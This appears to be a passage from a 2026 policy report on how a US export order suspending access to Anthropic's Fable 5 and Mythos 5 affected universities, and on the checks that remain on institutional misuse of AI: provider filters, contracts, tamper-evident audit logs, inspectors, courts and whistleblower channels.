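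On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. This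 is the company's own account, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a prompt receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to call this a release of the technology. Commerce could respond that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

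Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June for Mythos 5, allowing access for a list of named organisations and "their foreign national employees". It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter from the commerce secretary that set out what Anthropic had agreed to:

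- It would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce may bring back the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

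### What the order meant for universities

Commerce addressed the order to Anthropic, not to its customers. Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, no university had to separate its international members from the rest. If Anthropic had restored access only for Americans, universities with gateways would have had to do this immediately. The order's definition of a foreign national excluded citizens and lawful residents. Export rules generally treat only permanent residents as lawful residents, so the definition would have covered most students and researchers on visas.

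The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies find out which foreign nationals could reach the models, including indirectly through internal tools and automatic routing. On a university gateway, a request to a permitted model can fail and fall back to a restricted one without the student knowing. A university has records of its students' visa status, but its gateway usually doesn't need them. Adding them to the gateway would put a sensitive list into everyday use and could raise problems under discrimination law.

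The 26 June exemption would also have been a poor fit for universities, because it covered employees. An international postdoctoral researcher at a listed university would have qualified, but a master's student in the same laboratory might not have.

Few universities were ready even for the simple case, in which everyone lost access. McIntosh, of RMIT University Vietnam, argues in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help* that most could not have said that Friday which courses depended on Fable, which assessments assumed its abilities, what the fallback was or how long a switch would take. He suggests naming a person or small team to track AI developments and report to the committees that make decisions. This would be cheap, and the same person or team could keep the list of approved uses that European law makes advisable.

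Universities outside the United States also depend on a foreign government for access to AI models. On EdTech's *Put AI Sovereignty on Your Radar* raises the possibility that a model could be available one semester and restricted the next. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch". An institution can reduce the risk by testing a second model from another country, or an open-weight model on its own machines, before it needs one.

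The promise to report malicious activity may matter more in the long run than the 18 days of controls. If a provider finds misuse on a French university's gateway, it may now tell the US government as well as the university. The published summary of the conditions doesn't specify whether these reports would name the customer. A university should ask its provider about this, because the university may have promised its members that only it can connect a code to a name.

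### What outside checks remain

The most dependable checks on an institution are controls that it cannot switch off. A corrupt administrator can't turn off the provider's filters, even under zero data retention (ZDR). But filters work only on text, and a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether an agency wants to find payroll errors or people who attended a protest. Providers also relax these controls for customers they trust, such as Mythos 5's approved partners, so the safety of the most dangerous model depends more on the customer's honesty. An institution that runs an open-weight model has no provider to stop it.

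Contracts can prohibit uses whose purpose a filter can't recognise, such as evaluating employees from their private messages. These limits work fairly well against a single hospital or university, because the provider can afford to lose it as a customer. They work badly if the provider can't see breaches or needs the customer's money. The Pentagon dispute also showed that a government can make it expensive to insist on limits, and other suppliers will have noticed.

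Inspectors can look at what the provider can't see. Their main weakness is that they often depend on the institution they inspect for evidence, and sometimes on its leaders for their jobs. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Hospitals have accreditors and health regulators, and universities have auditors, but few of them are likely to have experience reading AI logs.

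Cheap technical measures could make it harder to hide evidence from an inspector. At the end of each day, the gateway could hash that day's metadata together with the previous day's hash and send the inspector the result, a short string that reveals nothing about what anyone asked. If somebody later alters or deletes an entry, the log will no longer produce the same string. This would have helped Duke, where testers found that nobody could independently verify the audit logs.

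Such a chain cannot reveal requests that never entered the log. To detect those, the inspector could ask the provider how many requests it received and compare that number with the log. If the provider counted 2 million and the log holds 1.9 million, someone has to explain the missing 100,000. Neither comparison requires reading any conversations. Neither would work on USAi as it stands unless the cloud companies that host the models supplied the count.

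Courts can overrule an institution or a government, but they are slow and can act only when someone brings a case. The lawsuit that Harvard Law Review describes reached the court on 23 June, 11 days into the export order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic could challenge its designation because it knew about it and could pay lawyers. If an agency uses a model and wrongly flags someone, that person may never learn that a model was involved. Legislatures can demand documents without waiting for a lawsuit, but a majority may not want to embarrass a government of its own party. In the US, GAO gives Congress expert staff for making such demands.

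Often only an institution's own staff know about misuse by its leaders. The analyst who saw the alert about the surgeon needs someone to tell if her manager does nothing. An anonymous reporting channel of the kind OpenAI suggests for its biology programme would not help her if the reports went to the chief executive's office. Laws against retaliation give some protection, though often only after the employee has lost her job. Staff who handle classified work also have fewer people they can lawfully tell. Providers could accept reports directly from customers' employees and pass serious ones to a regulator.

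An institution's AI logs can also expose employees who report wrongdoing. FHFA reminds its staff that they have no expectation of privacy on federal systems. An employee who asks USAi to help her write a complaint about her director leaves the draft where her agency's administrators can read it. Institutions should tell staff about this risk and give them a way to report outside the systems they monitor.
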